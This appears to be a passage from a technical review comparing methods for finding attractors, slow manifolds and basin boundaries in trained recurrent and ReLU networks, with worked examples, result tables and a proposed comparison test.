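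Phase drift could explain why the trajectory error is 0.5 despite this close match. A frequency difference of 0.01 Hz puts two oscillators 29 degrees apart after 8 seconds, which on a circle is a distance of half the radius. Reporting the phase error separately from the distance to the cycle would show whether phase drift is the reason.

The third network, from a 2024 study by Driscoll and colleagues, has to remember an angle during a delay. They described its memory as a ring attractor, a closed curve of slow points with one position for each angle. In Marraffa and colleagues' model, the ring contains only two fixed points, one stable and one a saddle. Two heteroclinic orbits (trajectories that connect different fixed points) run from the saddle to the stable point, one around each side, and together they close the ring.

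A simple equation for the stored angle θ has the same structure:

dθ/dt = −ε sin θ.

The stable point is at 0 degrees and the unstable point is at 180 degrees. The function tan(θ/2) is a Koopman eigenfunction with λ = −ε, which becomes infinite at the unstable point. With ε = 0.05, an angle of 90 degrees drifts to 84 degrees after 2 time units and to 62 degrees after 10.

In the real network, the rate of approach to the stable point was 0.0496 along the ring and 5.02 across it. States therefore reach the ring about 100 times faster than they drift along it, which is why the ring itself looks like an attractor. The drift has a time constant of about 20 time units. Marraffa and colleagues don't compare this with the length of the delay, although how accurately the network remembers depends on how the two compare.

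The number of fixed points found also depends on the fit. The model of the motion consists of two cubic polynomials in two variables, so it can have at most nine isolated fixed points. It could not represent a ring with five stable points and five saddles, plus the unstable point inside it, because that makes 11. Searching for fixed points in the full network from many starting points around the ring would test whether the cubic model missed any.

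Marraffa and colleagues suggest that rings of this kind are the common mechanism in networks trained on short-term memory. Ghazizadeh and Ching, in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, found more variety. They trained 1,524 networks to compare two patterns separated by a delay, then let each network run on without input from its state at the end of the delay:

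| How the network stored the pattern | Networks |
|---|---|
| At stable fixed points | 703 |
| Along slow surfaces leading to one fixed point | 534 |
| On the way to a limit cycle | 182 |
| A mixture, depending on the stimulus | 105 |

The networks with slow surfaces tolerated delays up to twice as long as those in training, then gradually forgot. They also withstood noise in the stimulus much better than networks that stored patterns at fixed points, where noise could push the state into the wrong basin. The task used separate patterns instead of a continuous angle, so these results don't contradict the two-point ring, but they show that a memory doesn't need its own attractor if the delay is short enough.

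### Tracing boundaries in ReLU networks

Eisenmann and colleagues compute basin boundaries directly from the weights of networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). The basic form of these networks is

F(h) = Ah + W max(0, h) + b,

where A is diagonal and b is a constant vector. Once we know which units are positive, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and F is an ordinary linear map plus a constant. The state space therefore consists of regions with one such map each. With P ReLUs there can be 2ᴾ regions.

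The algorithm builds the stable manifold of a saddle in five steps:

1. Find the saddle with SCYFI, an earlier algorithm for fixed points and cycles in these networks.
2. In the saddle's own region, take the flat surface spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1.
3. Sample points on this surface and run the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions.
4. Fit a surface to the points in each new region. Principal components give a flat piece, and a nonlinear version of the same technique gives a curved one.
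5. Repeat from the new regions.

Running forwards from the directions with magnitude above 1 gives the unstable manifold instead.

Computing a backward step requires knowing which region the previous state was in, which is unknown. The algorithm first guesses that it was in the same region as the current state, computes a candidate, and runs it forwards to check whether it returns to the current state. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries other regions.

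This works reliably only if the update is invertible. It is invertible if the Jacobians of neighbouring regions have determinants of the same sign. Eisenmann and colleagues add a penalty on negative determinants during training. Applying it to 1 percent of the regions, chosen along real trajectories, made nearly all regions satisfy the condition. But a network trained without the penalty may not be invertible, and its stable manifold may consist of disconnected parts.

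A two-unit example shows how the boundary bends:

h₁ becomes 2h₁ + max(0, h₂ − 1),  h₂ becomes 0.5h₂.

The origin is a saddle, and its stable manifold forms the boundary. Where h₂ is below 1, the boundary is the line h₁ = 0. Boundary states with h₂ between 1 and 2 land on that line in one step, so they satisfy 2h₁ + h₂ − 1 = 0, or h₁ = −(h₂ − 1)/2. Boundary states with h₂ between 2 and 4 land on this second piece in one step, which gives h₁ = 0.75 − 0.625h₂.

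The boundary therefore bends again at h₂ = 2, although the same linear map applies everywhere above 1. Extending the second piece to h₂ = 4 would put the boundary at −1.5 instead of −1.75. The main algorithm could miss such a bend because it fits only one piece per region, and that piece is flat when the region's linear map has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. Eisenmann and colleagues provide a slower fallback that follows many more points and groups them into separate pieces, but they expect the main algorithm to be sufficient for networks that imitate smooth flows.

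### Tests on basins and chaos

In two-dimensional test maps, the traced boundary matched the basin found by simulating a grid of starting states. In two of these maps, the boundary belonged to a saddle cycle of three or four points, so a search for saddle fixed points alone would have missed it.

For larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues scored the traced manifold by following trajectories from points on it and from random points. For each trajectory, they divided the smallest squared distance to the saddle by the squared distance at the start. This ratio should be close to 0 for points on the manifold. The score is the share of random points whose ratio exceeds every ratio on the manifold, minus the median ratio on the manifold, so its maximum is 1.

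| What the network learned to reproduce | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator with two attractors | 2 | 0.97 |
| Model of a two-way decision | 15 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | 0.78 |
| Voltage of a cortical neuron | 25 | 0.76 |

In the Lorenz network, the median ratio on the manifold was 0.12, so a typical point came no closer to the saddle than 35 percent of its starting distance. Numerical error may explain some of this, because tiny errors grow along the unstable direction and carry trajectories away from the saddle. The score doesn't measure how far the traced boundary is from the true one, so we can't compare it with Dabholkar and Barak's test on random curves.

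In the decision network, the two attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary between their basins, so neither choice was much easier to disturb. The neuron network had a stable resting point and a cycle of 38 steps that reproduced the cell's spikes. The resting point was 1.2 from the boundary, and the lowest part of the cycle was 2.3 from it. Starting the model spiking could therefore take a smaller push than stopping it at that part of the cycle.

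The same algorithm can find evidence of chaos. If the stable and unstable manifolds of the same saddle cross, the crossing is a homoclinic point, and repeated stretching and folding around it creates chaotic trajectories. Eisenmann and colleagues found such crossings in a two-dimensional map and confirmed them with formulas. The chaotic set in that map attracts nearby trajectories, but a homoclinic point alone does not guarantee this.

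They also trained an 80-unit network on a human electrocardiogram and found a crossing between manifolds of two different saddles. They treat this as confirmation of chaos in the signal, which is too strong because a one-way connection between two saddles can occur without chaos. Confirming chaos would also require a connection back. The network's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, was slightly positive at 0.0074. This is evidence of weak chaos in the fitted network, but only indirect evidence of it in the heart.

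Eigenfunctions with |μ| above 1 can't replace this test, because a continuous one must be zero everywhere on a bounded chaotic set. Otherwise, its value would grow without limit.

### What piecewise linearity buys and excludes

Because the network is piecewise linear, the method can compute backward steps explicitly and work on the network's actual steps, without the conversion to a flow that Dabholkar and Barak use. Earlier methods for piecewise-linear maps were practical only up to about five dimensions. Eisenmann and colleagues timed theirs on networks of up to 100 units. The time hardly grew with the number of units when the number of regions was fixed, or with the number of regions when they searched only regions that the data visited. Restricting the search this way avoids a worst case that is exponential in the number of ReLUs, but leaves the boundary unknown outside those regions.

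The method doesn't work on tanh networks, GRUs or LSTMs, which make up most of the memory networks in the Koopman studies. We could train a ReLU network to imitate one of them, but we would then find the boundary of the ReLU network rather than that of the original. The method also depends on finding every relevant saddle, and it can't represent a manifold that chaos has folded into a fractal.

### Where the methods should agree

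| Method | Finds | Needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian switching | a linear model for each state | training together with the network | may change the fixed points |
| Spectral submanifolds | a slow surface and the motion on it | a known fixed point, smooth dynamics, a gap between rates | states far from the surface, or a fixed point that disappears |
| Manifold tracing | stable and unstable manifolds | ReLUs, an invertible update, known saddles | fractal manifolds, too many regions |
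| Eigenfunction with positive λ | a function that is zero on the separatrix | the update at any state, known attractors | false zeros, missed boundaries |

The results agree most clearly on the separatrix. For a saddle on the boundary between two basins, Dabholkar and Barak's eigenfunction should be zero exactly on the stable manifold that Eisenmann and colleagues trace. The distance from an attractor to this surface should equal the length of the shortest push from the attractor that reaches it.

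The slow surface of a stable fixed point should likewise be the set where the faster principal eigenfunctions are zero, as the curve h₂ = h₁² is in the small system. The methods should also give the same rates at the fixed point and the same frequency for a limit cycle. If they don't, at least one fit is wrong.

A submanifold and an eigenfunction still give different information about states that haven't reached the surface. In the two-unit ReLU example, the unstable manifold is the line h₂ = 0. Projecting the state (−0.4, 2) straight onto this line gives h₁ = −0.4, which is left of the saddle, but the state ends up on the right because the boundary at h₂ = 2 is at h₁ = −0.5. An eigenfunction that is accurate at that state gives the correct side. Marraffa and colleagues needed a separate calculation to find the boundary in the full space. They measured how fast neighbouring trajectories separated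 on a two-dimensional plane and took the ridges of high separation as the boundary.

### A test on one network

Nobody appears to have compared these methods with Koopman eigenfunctions on the same trained network. Smith and colleagues compared their method with ordinary linearisation, and the other two groups relied mainly on simulation and known systems.

Manifold tracing needs ReLUs, but the theory of spectral submanifolds needs smooth dynamics, so we can't apply both to the same network. We could instead apply them to two nearly identical networks, by training a ReLU network with two or more memories and then making a copy that replaces max(0, x) with the smooth function ln(1 + exp(100x))/100, which differs from it by at most 0.007. We could then simulate both to check whether the replacement noticeably moved the attractors or boundaries.

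The test should measure at least four things:

- **Boundary error.** Repeat the test on random curves with each method, and report how far its crossings are from the true ones.
- **Pushes.** Compare the shortest push that each method proposes, and check by simulation that it changes the memory.
- **Drift.** Start the network at several points along a slow curve and compare the predicted and actual positions after delays longer than those in training.
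- **Cost.** Count the network updates and the computing time, including the search for fixed points and any failed fits.

The test should also include the flat boundary from the saddle's Jacobian and a classifier trained on simulated outcomes as simpler alternatives. The network should have at least three memories, because a test with only two would not show whether a method misses a boundary or adds a false one between other pairs.
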